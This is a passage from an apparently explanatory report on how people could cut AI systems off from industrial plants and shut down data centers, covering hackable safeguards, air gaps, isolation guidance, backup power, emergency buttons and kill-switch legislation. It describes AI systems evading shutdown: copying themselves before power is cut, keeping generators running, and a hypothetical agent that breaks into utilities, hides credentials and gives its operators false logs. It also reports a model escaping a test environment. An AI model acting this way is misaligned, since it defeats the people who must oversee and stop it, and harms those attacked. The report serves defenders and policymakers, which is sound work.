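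The adversary deliberately causes the rise in pressure, suppresses the alarm and disables the SIS, so the probability of each of these three events becomes 1. Only the mechanical trip can still prevent the accident, and the attempt succeeds 1 time in 100. If the owner has removed the trip, nothing prevents the accident.

Suppose instead the owner replaces the mechanical trip with a digital one that fails only 1 time in 1,000. Random accidents become ten times rarer, at one in ten million years, so an engineer who considers only random failures would correctly report an improvement. But the adversary's chance of success rises from 1% to 100%.

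Repeated attempts at one plant are not independent, because a valve that opened on Monday will probably open on Tuesday, and the first attempt may alert the staff. An adversary would have a better chance by attacking 100 similar plants at once. If each plant's mechanical trip had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Nuclear engineers already do part of this calculation. Dorman reported that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failures reliably. The NRC guidance therefore allows applicants to set that probability to 1 and calculate how much the risk of core damage increases. The failure is not considered significant if the risk of core damage rises by less than one in a million per year and the risk of a large early release of radioactivity rises by less than one in ten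 million per year. To represent an intruder, the analysis would have to set the probability to 1 for every digital system the intruder could reach at the same time, including systems that back each other up.

### Security PHA Review

Many plants already have the list of accidents that such an analysis needs. In a process hazard analysis (PHA), engineers go through a plant section by section and record what could go wrong, how it could start, how bad it would be and which safeguards would prevent it. The method that Marszal and McGlone, in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, describe adds the question of whether an attacker could defeat everything on each line. The steps below follow the outline from ISA, the automation engineers' society that published the book:

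1. Take a scenario from the PHA and check whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could cause it. If not, move to the next scenario.
2. Check whether that person could also disable each safeguard. If even one safeguard cannot be hacked, move on.
3. If the cause and every safeguard can be hacked, look up how severe the consequence would be and assign the security level that the equipment needs.
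4. If the consequence is severe, consider adding a safeguard that cannot be hacked. The scenario then no longer determines the security level.

Three invented examples show how this works:

| Scenario | Cause hackable? | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller opens a feed valve too far and a vessel bursts | Yes | Alarm, digital SIS, relief valve | Move on, because the relief valve cannot be hacked |
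| A turbine loses its load and overspeeds | Yes, by opening the generator's breaker | Digital governor, electronic trip | Hackable, so consider a mechanical trip |
| A worker leaves a hand-operated drain open | No | Level alarm | Move on |

An ISA interview gives relief valves and current overload relays as examples of non-hackable safeguards. The relays need checking at each plant, since many new ones contain a microprocessor.

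The method is cheap because it reuses work the plant's engineers have already done, and it directs money to the few places where a mechanical device would matter most. It also fits existing practice. According to ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*, IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment of every SIS, and a 2017 ISA technical report likewise includes a search for scenarios in which the cause and all barriers are hackable. Consequence-driven engineering at Idaho National Laboratory also starts from the worst physical outcomes.

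The main weakness of this kind of review is that it gives a safeguard full credit if it cannot be hacked, even if the safeguard is too small or badly maintained. Designers usually size a relief valve for one failure at a time, such as a single feed valve stuck open. An intruder could open every feed valve and stop the cooling at the same time, and the relief valve might then open as designed but release too little fluid. Reviewers would have to recalculate the capacity it needs for combinations of causes that the original process hazard analysis may have dismissed as too unlikely.

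The method also covers only the accidents on the list. McGlone writes in *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* that plants still need their normal cybersecurity assessments. This kind of review might miss an intruder who safely shuts a plant down every morning, even though customers would lose power.

### The case against mechanical devices

Many engineers prefer digital protection for good reasons. Besides seizing as idle breakers do, mechanical devices can drift as their springs weaken, and they give no sign that they have failed. For a fault that only a test can reveal, a standard approximation is

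probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A relief valve that fails once in 100 years and is tested every two years has a failure probability of 0.01, the value in the calculation above. If the owner tests it only every ten years, the probability rises to 0.05, which also raises an adversary's chance of success.

Mechanical protection devices are difficult to test often. To test a relief valve thoroughly, workers often remove it from the vessel and test it on a bench, which may mean stopping the process. A full test of an overspeed bolt requires running the turbine faster than normal, which strains the machine. A digital system, by contrast, can check much of its own circuitry every few seconds and report a fault before the protection is needed.

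Measured failure rates would help settle the matter, but they depend heavily on the equipment and its maintenance. At Salem, the automatic trip failed on two valid signals in four days. One of the two breakers had also failed in a trip on 6 January 1983 that the NRC later analyzed. The NRC reported related problems with breakers of other designs at the McGuire and San Onofre plants. These records do not yield a general failure rate, because they leave out the many times that breakers opened correctly. Engineers often assume a failure probability of 0.01 for a relief valve in clean fluid, but fluid that clogs or corrodes the valve can make failure much more likely. For digital systems, the most important number is the probability that all channels fail together, which Dorman considered too uncertain to use.

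The engineers are probably right that digital protection prevents more accidents in many applications. This is a reason to add it, but a weak reason to remove the mechanical device, because a plant can have both and either can stop the process. Having both means more maintenance and more false trips, and each false trip interrupts the power supply.

An intruder can also weaken devices that software cannot control by falsifying maintenance records. Many plants schedule their tests in a database, and someone who marked overdue tests as complete could leave relief valves untested for years. A metal tag on each valve showing its last test date would let a crew check the database.

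## Air gaps, one-way links and isolation on demand

An air gap is meant to keep an intruder from reaching a plant's computers, whereas relief valves and padlocks limit what an intruder can do after taking them over. Strictly, the term means that no cable or radio link connects a system to any other system. People also use it loosely for plants that have some connection, so the table separates four arrangements.

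| Arrangement | What keeps commands out | What an intruder on the outside network can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never connected | There is no cable or radio link | Nothing over the network; someone has to carry the attack in |
| Sends data out through a data diode | The link has no hardware for carrying data inward | Read or falsify the copies that leave the plant |
| Connected, with a planned way to disconnect | Ordinary security software, until someone disconnects the plant | Try to get in over the link until then |
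| Separated by network settings | A table or rule stored in network equipment | Change the setting, after taking control of that equipment |

An air gap meets the test for a human-only control point because no command can install a cable. A data diode also meets it for incoming commands. But both protect only the network path into the plant. The controllers behind them usually remain programmable and will run a malicious program if somebody brings it in.

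### Why a diode cannot carry a command back

A plant's managers usually want production figures in the office, and a turbine's manufacturer may want to monitor its vibration. A data diode lets such readings out without letting data in. Vendors also sell it as a "unidirectional gateway", an alternative name listed in *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST.

In the optical version, a light-emitting diode on the plant's side sends the data as flashes, and a photodetector on the office side turns them back into electrical pulses. The office side has no light source on that link and the plant side has no detector, so even an intruder who rewrote every program on the office computer couldn't use the link to send data back. Curt Nilsen, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, developed such a link while working on arms-control monitoring, as described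 in Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*.

The missing return path also makes legitimate transfers less reliable. Normally the receiving computer confirms what arrives, and the sender resends anything that was lost. A diode blocks the confirmations, so the sender has to add redundancy without knowing whether anything got through. If the link lost 1 message in 1,000 at random, sending each message three times would cut the loss to 0.001³, or one in a billion. Losses that come in bursts would be harder to overcome.

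A diode also has to point the right way. Sandia describes its link as letting information into a private network while keeping that network's secrets in. At a power plant, a diode facing that way would let commands in and keep readings from leaving. Some owners install one in each direction so that systems can exchange requests and answers, but this restores a path for an attack. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, classes this arrangement as an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side handles the incoming data.

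The NRC favors data diodes at reactors. In a 2022 draft of its cybersecurity guide, it described an acceptable design that puts safety systems on the innermost network level and lets data flow only outward. It preferred links that enforce this direction in hardware. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the final guide.

The draft also warned that a diode alone is not adequate protection. Attackers can get around it through suppliers, portable media, wireless devices or physical presence. Routine maintenance also bypasses the diode, because someone has to carry software updates in. The draft asked owners to ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way, but neither check would catch new malware that the supplier unknowingly included.

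### Separation that exists only in settings

Many companies keep office and plant traffic apart without laying separate cables. Both kinds of computer plug into the same switch, the box that passes messages around a local network, and the switch sorts them by a table in its memory:

```
port 1 -> network 10 (office)
port 2 -> network 20 (plant)
```

A network switch can separate a plant from an office by passing messages only between ports with the same network number. Engineers call each group of ports with the same number a virtual local area network, or VLAN. If the plant's ports are numbered 20 and the office's are numbered 10, an administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can join the two networks by changing the 20 to a 10, without touching a cable.

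Firewalls have the same weakness, since they allow or block traffic according to stored rules. Scott, in *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, calls the rule set both the greatest strength and the greatest weakness of a firewall. The owner can change the rules to meet new needs, but an intruder who controls the firewall can change them too.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, calls VLANs and similar settings "minimally effective" separation and accepts them only as an interim measure. It is also wary of software-defined networking, in which a central program configures all of a company's network equipment. An intruder who took over that program could remove many barriers at once.

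### Preparing a plant for disconnection

Most plants need their connections in normal times, so governments have been urging owners to prepare to cut them in a crisis. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries published joint advice on how to do this, *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026). The partners came from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* gives advanced AI as one of the reasons for the advice.

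The joint advice distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A plant is physically separate if its network shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the plant and keep it working. Owners have to separate the plant's network first, because a plant that shares equipment with the office may stop working when someone disconnects it.

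Suppose one cable connects a water company's plant network to its office network, and the shift supervisor unplugs it. The pumps keep running, but the next operator on duty can't log in, because a server in the office checks the passwords. The plant's computers may also be unable to connect to one another, because they look up each other's addresses on an office server. If a pump controller then fails, the technician can't reach the backup copy of its program over the network, because it is stored on an office system.

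Virtual machines are harder to isolate, because the SCADA server may be a program running on the same physical computer as the payroll system. Unplugging a cable doesn't separate the two, and switching the computer off stops both. An intruder who controls the underlying computer can usually control everything that runs on it.

Many plants set their clocks from the internet or the office network, a dependency that is easy to overlook. Without that connection, an ordinary quartz clock may drift by 20 parts per million, or about 156 seconds over 90 days. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions would end up more than five minutes apart, enough for some login systems to reject a correct password. A reference clock inside the plant network would keep its computers synchronized.

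The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only one or a few may miss some dependencies. If the treatment works gets its clock time from the pumping station, which gets it from the internet, a test that cuts only the treatment works' outside links will not reveal the problem. It will appear only when the company cuts the pumping station's outside links as well.

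The advice often uses the word "must", but to describe best practice, not law. The US program of the same name, which CISA launched in May 2026, is not binding either. But *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that owners will find the program hard to ignore after an incident.

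### A five-step plan for a transmission company

The joint advice includes a plan for a fictitious company that runs high-voltage power lines. Its control center has links to substations, corporate systems, neighboring grid companies and an independent system operator, which coordinates the grid across a region. As the threat grows, the company takes these steps:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT network.
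2. Stop staff on the company's own premises from reaching it remotely.
3. Cut all links between OT and other systems.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' OT.
5. Isolate the OT network and vital systems completely.

The early steps are the least disruptive. An engineer who can't log in from home can drive to work, but a company that loses its data link to the system operator has to help balance the grid with less information. The advice is therefore for owners to work out these dependencies with their partners beforehand and arrange emergency communications.

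The company also decides in advance what will trigger each step. This suits a threat that builds over weeks, such as the approach of a war, better than a fast intruder. Many companies might not find the manager who can authorize step 3 within the 16 minutes that one of Booz Allen's models needed to reach the control zone. An intruder who set off no alarms might not trigger even step 1. To guard against both, a company could authorize the person on shift to go straight to step 5.

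The method of disconnection determines whether software can reverse it. If an operator disables a network port with a command, another command can enable it again. An unplugged cable has to be plugged back in by hand, although a forgotten second link would still connect the two sides. The agencies want owners to keep checking for such links, for example by automatically testing whether a computer on one side can reach the other. They also want a printed copy of the plan, so that staff can read it if the computers are down.

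Isolation doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that CISA tells US operators to assume attackers already have some access to the plant network. Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security vendor Xage, told the magazine that isolation is not enough for owners who lack control inside their networks. Xage has an interest in selling such controls, but his point is sound. CISA and its Australian counterpart both pair isolation with recovery, which requires owners to keep backups and practice replacing compromised systems.

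An AI system running in a distant data center would lose contact with the plant when someone cut the last link. Any software it had left on the plant's computers would remain, and might include a smaller model if a server there had enough computing power. An AI tool that the plant's vendor had installed on site would also keep running.

### Three months alone

The three-month target comes from earlier guidance, *CI Fortify* (2025), in which the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to develop the ability to cut vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA has a looser goal of "weeks to months" and hopes that isolation and recovery can mitigate the threat "within the next few years", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

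In three months a plant could use up its stocks of fuel and chemicals, and other operators would be competing for the same supplies and repair firms. Staff would also have to do by hand whatever the computers used to do across the boundary, even if they could run the plant itself without its normal controls.

The joint advice concedes three security costs:

- **Missed patches.** Software in the plant goes without security fixes. This matters less while the plant is isolated, since few attackers can reach it, and most on the day someone reconnects it.
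- **Less outside visibility.** A security firm that normally watches the plant's network from elsewhere can no longer see it. A data diode could keep some of this information flowing out, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations.
- **More removable media.** Staff have to carry files in on USB drives and similar devices. They can scan the drives on a separate computer first, but that computer may itself miss updates and fail to recognize newer malware.

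The reliance on removable media is probably the most serious of these costs, because attackers have already used it to cross an air gap.

### Stuxnet

The Australian Signals Directorate describes Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, as the first malware to target OT. The malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives and in the project files that engineers use to program controllers. Security researchers later traced early infections to Iranian companies in industrial automation, so a supplier may have unknowingly carried it into the plant, though public accounts still differ on who did.

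Once inside, Stuxnet changed the controllers' programs so that the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It needed no outside commands because its code contained the whole plan. An air gap therefore offers little protection against an attack that can work alone once someone or something carries it across.

The gap still made the attack much harder. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant in advance and could not steer the malware once it was inside. Booz Allen's models had a live connection and received immediate feedback on which attempts had failed. An AI system that had to send its work across an air gap would get that feedback only when a drive or laptop came back out, if at all. However, researchers have shown that malware on an isolated computer can leak small amounts of data through unintended physical signals.

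How much this protects against future AI systems depends on how well they can plan an attack without trial and error. A model with a plant's engineering documents and a good simulation could test much of its attack away from the plant. Stuxnet shows that a determined attacker could do this in 2010, but one case is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed.

The NRC's draft guide tells reactor owners to protect standalone systems as diligently as connected ones. Its example is the maintenance laptop, which needs protection even though it isn't permanently connected. The guide also notes that many off-the-shelf devices now contain communications hardware, so a technician who installs one may connect an isolated system by accident.

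### Why dispersed utilities stay connected

A chemical company can draw a boundary at its plant's fence, but a transmission company's equipment may be spread over hundreds of kilometers, and most substations have no staff. If a company with 200 substations cut the links to all of them and put one operator in each around the clock, it would need about five people per substation to cover every shift, so it would have to find about 1,000 trained operators. They would also need a way to coordinate. The owners of remotely managed solar and wind farms face a similar problem.

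The practical alternative is to isolate the company's OT as a whole while keeping the links between its sites. A company with its own fiber-optic cables can reserve a pair of fibers for control traffic to keep it physically separate from office traffic. But an intruder who gets into one unattended substation may be able to reach the control center from there.

Many companies have to rent their links from telecommunications carriers. A carrier's "private network" often runs on shared equipment that separates customers by labels on their traffic, which is again separation by settings. The joint advice is for owners to treat every carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device at each end. An intruder inside the carrier's network then can't read the commands or forge new ones, but can still cut the link. An encrypted link still fails the test for a human-only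 control point, because encryption depends on software and secret keys, and an intruder who takes over the encrypting device can send commands to the substation.

### How many plants are really isolated

The evidence suggests that connections to other networks are widespread, but it does not show what percentage of systems are truly isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate expects that operators "may initially struggle" to isolate their vital systems completely, which suggests that many could not do so today. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, from CISA and three other US agencies, reports incidents that specifically targeted internet-connected OT but does not count them. In the Monterrey intrusion, an industrial gateway could be reached from the water utility's office network.

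Even a good survey would probably overstate isolation, because managers can report only the connections they know about. The NCSC points out that an unsecured radio link may be missing from a plant's network diagrams. Internet scans find only equipment that responds from the public internet, so they miss a contractor's laptop or a controller that an intruder could reach through the office network.

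An on-site inspection is more reliable. The NRC's draft guide describes one that follows every communication connection from each important device to its end to find undocumented links. Where tracing a cable is impractical, the draft allows electronic checks that work at least as well. Such an inspection takes far more work than a questionnaire, and it has to be repeated because a technician can add a modem after the inspectors leave.

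## Cutting the power to a data center

Cutting a plant's network links can keep an AI system out of the plant, but the system keeps running wherever its computers are. To stop it, people would have to shut down those computers, most obviously by cutting their electricity. AI companies run their large models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid by opening a breaker, but the computers will usually keep running because owners design these buildings to survive a power failure.

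### From the grid to the rack

Power reaches a large data center over a high-voltage line, passing through a breaker that the utility controls and then the site's main breakers. Transformers lower the voltage. A transfer switch connects the equipment to either the grid or the site's generators.

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the transfer switch and the servers. It consists of batteries and the electronics that convert their current into the form the servers use. In the most common design for large UPSs, the servers' current always passes through these electronics, so the batteries take over without a gap when the incoming supply fails. Cables or metal bars then carry the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Many servers have two power supplies, each fed by its own chain of equipment.

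| Control point | Who holds it | What operates it | What happens when it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid breaker | The utility | A remote command, or a mechanical button on the breaker | The site moves to batteries, then generators |
| Site's main breaker | The data center's operator | A remote command or a button | The same |
| Transfer switch | The operator | A controller, often with a handle as a backup | The batteries carry the load until the switch connects another source |
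| Generator breaker | The operator | A controller or a button | Other generators take over its share, if they have the capacity |
| UPS output breaker | The operator | Usually a handle, sometimes also a trip coil | Everything on that chain loses power |
| Rack breaker | The operator or a tenant | Usually a handle; some racks also have outlets that switch over the network | The rack stops, if its second feed is open too |

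Only the last two devices stop the computers directly. A hand-operated rack breaker is a human-only control point for stopping its rack, unlike an outlet that can be switched over the network.

Software controls much of the backup power system. When the grid voltage disappears, the transfer switch's controller signals the generators to start, waits until their output is steady and moves the contacts. An intruder who reprogrammed that controller could leave the site without backup power. An AI system that depended on the servers would benefit from keeping them powered, which the controller's ordinary program already does.

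### A 100-megawatt site without its feed

Consider a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) and has batteries for five minutes. The batteries must hold

100 MW × 5/60 hour ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours

Standby diesel generators typically start and take the load within 10 to 30 seconds. If they need 30 seconds, the batteries will have used a tenth of their energy when the generators take over. Diesel consumption is then

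100,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.27 liters per kWh = 648,000 liters a day

Many owners keep enough fuel on site for one to three days. A site with two days' worth would have about 1.3 million liters when it lost its feed. To run for longer than two days, it would need about 20 road tankers a day, each carrying some 32,000 liters.

The authorities could therefore shut down the site by disconnecting the feed and turning the tankers back, but this would take two days. It could take much longer if someone, or an AI system in control of the site's software, switched off the less important servers. At a tenth of the load, the same tanks would last about 20 days.

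Stopping the generators as well would shorten this to five minutes, which may still be long enough for a model to copy itself elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1 terabyte, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in 80 seconds. To prevent such copying, operators would have to cut the network before the power.

Outages in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, have tested backup power on a large scale. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes a transmission line failure in July 2024 that involved 1.5 gigawatts. The data centers' own protection systems responded to repeated voltage dips by switching to backup power, without anyone disconnecting them, and the grid suddenly had far more electricity than it needed. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers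 it served ran on backup power for several days.

The US government now relies on data centers' ability to keep running without the grid. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use their generators to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Another order that month allowed Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana, to push data centers off it, according to Hoplamazian (2026) in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*.

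Backup power sometimes fails. Generators may not start, often because of a dead starting battery, and transfer switches can jam. Owners install spare units for this reason, so anyone planning a shutdown should expect most of the site to stay on.

### The emergency power-off button

Firefighters need to know that the equipment in a burning room has no power before they spray water on it. In a computer room, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the circuits live after the mains are switched off. Many computer rooms therefore have an emergency power-off (EPO) button. Pressing it trips the breakers that feed the room, disconnects the UPS batteries from the servers and usually stops the air conditioning.

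An emergency power off (EPO) button is the closest equivalent in a data center to pulling the plug. Like the pump's stop buttons, it is a human-only control point only if it is wired directly to the breakers' trip coils rather than through a controller. Even then, it commonly needs a working control supply to energize the coils, and a break in the wiring may go unnoticed until someone tests the circuit.

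The National Electrical Code, which US states and cities adopt into law, does not require these buttons in every computer room. Article 645 of the code offers owners more flexible wiring rules if they meet certain conditions, one of which is a control that disconnects the room's electronic equipment and its dedicated air conditioning. Authorized staff and firefighters must be able to reach the control during a fire. Owners who follow the code's general wiring rules instead do not need it.

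Recent editions also exempt "critical operations data systems", which include systems a business needs to run continuously. To qualify, the owner must have an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff available at all times to guide firefighters, and equipment to detect and put out fires. The owner can then leave out the button that any firefighter could press and rely on trained employees to carry out the procedure.

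Operators have good reasons to do without an emergency power off (EPO) button. One mistaken press stops every server in the room, and people have confused EPO buttons with door releases. A sudden loss of power can also corrupt data and damage equipment. The code allows operators who keep the button to guard it, and they often put it under a hinged cover, sometimes with an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover.

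An emergency power off (EPO) button covers only its own room or zone. If a 100 MW site consists of 5 MW halls with one button each, someone would have to press 20 buttons to shut down the whole site. To keep the servers off, staff would then have to lock the breakers open.

### Texas and the remote switch

In June 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, which lets the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), remotely disconnect data centers and other large customers when the grid is under extreme stress (Inside Climate News, *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*). The threshold for large customers is 75 MW, though the state's Public Utility Commission can lower it. ERCOT can have the disconnection equipment installed before a new customer connects, unless losing power would endanger lives at the customer's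 site.

Legislators were responding to a winter storm in 2021, when at least 246 people died and millions of households lost power while some industrial sites kept theirs. The provision only frees electricity for other customers, though reporters have called it a "kill switch". ERCOT can tell a data center to switch to its own generators, and the data center would switch automatically if ERCOT disconnected it without asking.

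On 24 July 2026, the commission first applied SB 6 to a data center paired with an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, a law firm's account of the order, describes a plan to connect a 260 MW AI data center, developed in partnership with Google, behind the same grid connection as a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. Another data center of 265 MW already had approval to use that connection. ERCOT wanted both data centers, totaling 525.5 MW, to disconnect in an emergency. The developers objected that this was double-counting because the wind farm could supply only half that amount.

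The commission sided with ERCOT, and the arithmetic supports that decision. If only the first data center disconnects while the wind farm is at full output, the second could still take 260 MW, leaving 5.5 MW for the public grid. If both disconnect, the grid gets all 265.5 MW.

The new data center must disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The obligation stays with the site if the owners sell it, and the commission will review it after three to five years. Crusoe, the company that first proposed the project, had argued that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and cause data loss. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the developers had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

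Although half an hour is quick for a heat wave, it is slow for stopping software that can copy itself in minutes. The switch also works over a network. ERCOT sends an instruction, and the utility or the customer normally carries it out by commanding a breaker from a control room. An intruder in those systems could block a real disconnection or cause a false one, and suddenly dropping hundreds of megawatts of demand could disturb the grid, as it did in Virginia. A worker who could reach the substation could still open the breaker by hand, but this would take longer.

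### Data centers with their own power plants

A utility cannot cut the power to a data center that generates all its own electricity. The Armstrong County site includes 933 MW of gas turbines under construction that will not connect to the grid, according to White & Case. Inside Climate News reports that developers often build their own gas plants, or locate near existing ones, to lower transmission costs and secure a supply.

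Fuel then becomes the main thing outsiders can cut. At 40% efficiency, 933 MW of turbines at full output would burn roughly 5 million cubic meters of gas a day, far too much to store in ordinary tanks. The pipeline company could cut off the site's gas within hours by closing a valve. Some pipeline valves have only a handwheel, and others accept remote commands. But the site might have a second fuel, and the pipeline company might refuse to act without a court order.

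Cutting off the fuel supply would not quickly stop a nuclear plant, because a reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. White & Case expects upcoming cases to show whether Texas will apply the same disconnection rules to data centers beside nuclear plants. Even if it does, disconnecting the site from the grid would not necessarily disconnect the data center from the reactor.

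On-site generation therefore moves control of the power supply from a utility, which answers to a public regulator, to the site's owner and fuel supplier. SB 6 may speed up this shift. White & Case suggest that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to build long-duration storage and power systems with no grid connection. The law could thus lead some owners to build data centers that the state cannot shut down by cutting grid power.

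Better figures may come from an audit that Abbott ordered on 3 August 2026. In it, every data center waiting to connect to the Texas grid is asked how it will get its power. The audit will not cover sites that never applied for a connection.

### Why a lawful shutdown would be slow

US officials who wanted to cut a data center's power because of what its computers were doing would also need legal authority. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this swiftly within the law. They place a power cut at the end of a sequence of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

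1. The developer or the company using the AI system detects the problem. The system may conceal what it is doing.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from networks and revokes its credentials. It may hold accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on other companies' computers.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
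5. The authorities compel internet companies to cut the facility's connections. Missing one connection is enough to fail.
6. The utility or grid operator disconnects the facility from the grid. Backup power may keep it running, or the AI system may use computers abroad.

The sixth response matters only if the others fail. They could fail because the developer refuses to act, cannot act, or has lost control of its own monitoring and passwords, or because people cannot agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable AI system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying their data. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that the failures occur together, as it would for the digital protection layers in a power plant.

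Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, runs on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building shared by several companies. The model's developer has no operational control over the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials under the firm's billing account. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives it false logs.

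They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. In a threat to civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. If an agent could move to other computers faster than anyone could detect it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not work. A power cut is most useful between these extremes, when the system is harmful but tied to hardware that people can identify.

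The white paper lists five failure modes, one of which is the difficulty of identifying that hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centers where companies train models. Many would fall below the Texas threshold of 75 MW. Another failure mode is backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connections. The white paper also lists legal and institutional uncertainties about who could order a disconnection and who would have to obey.

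Grid rules do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect a customer whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route if the companies involved won't act voluntarily. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

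The Energy Department's orders of July 2026 got data centers off the grid without a long court case, but they addressed a shortage of electricity. Officials would have to stretch the same powers to cover a dangerous computer program when electricity was plentiful, and a company could challenge that in court. The company could also start its generators unless the order covered those too. Nobody has tested how judges would respond in a real emergency, so the finding is based on legal analysis, with little practical experience to support it.

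Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, makes a shutdown sound much easier. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, he says that shutting down a single building or data center "could be trivially easy" and might mean literally pulling a plug. The two views are compatible because Vermeer is describing the physical act, which is easy for someone with access to the right breakers. Colgan and colleagues are asking how officials could force a shutdown if the operator did not cooperate.

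The scenario also shows why opening the grid breaker is the wrong way to stop an agent in a shared building. A server with eight AI chips may draw about 10 kilowatts, or one ten-thousandth of a 100 MW site. Cutting the site's feed to stop that server would put every tenant on backup power and leave the agent running. Opening the rack's breakers would stop it at once and disturb hardly anyone else. The operator would need to know which rack to switch off and have someone on site willing to do it.

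### Two bills aimed at developers

Congress has concentrated on shutting down models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September.

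Both bills would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut their systems down, but they differ on who could use it. Lieu and Moran's House bill would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency authority to overrule a company and require a shutdown if a system might cause catastrophic harm. Kennedy's bill would leave control with the companies, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*.

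Neither bill had passed by late September. The House bill had stalled, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the Emergency Button Act, and on 24 September Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. Blocking the fast track did not defeat the Senate bill, although NDTV Profit calls the proposal "rejected". According to ITPro, it could be months before the president signs anything.

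The government has already forced one shutdown without either law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so in effect the order shut the models down worldwide. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may do this. The episode shows how quickly a shutdown can work when the developer controls the model and obeys. Such an order would not have stopped the agent in the Brown scenario, because its developer could not switch it off.

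Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) consider it unsettled even who should decide, as well as what a switch would shut off and when using it would be justified.

Many technical objections concern AI systems that run in more than one place. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". The law professor Thinh Nguyen adds that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that gives the model its memory and tools. If a developer shut down the model, the harness could connect to another company's model and continue. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told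 Fox News that some AI systems may run on computers outside US jurisdiction, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. But she sees a use for emergency shutdowns at several layers, a more moderate position than the headline suggests.

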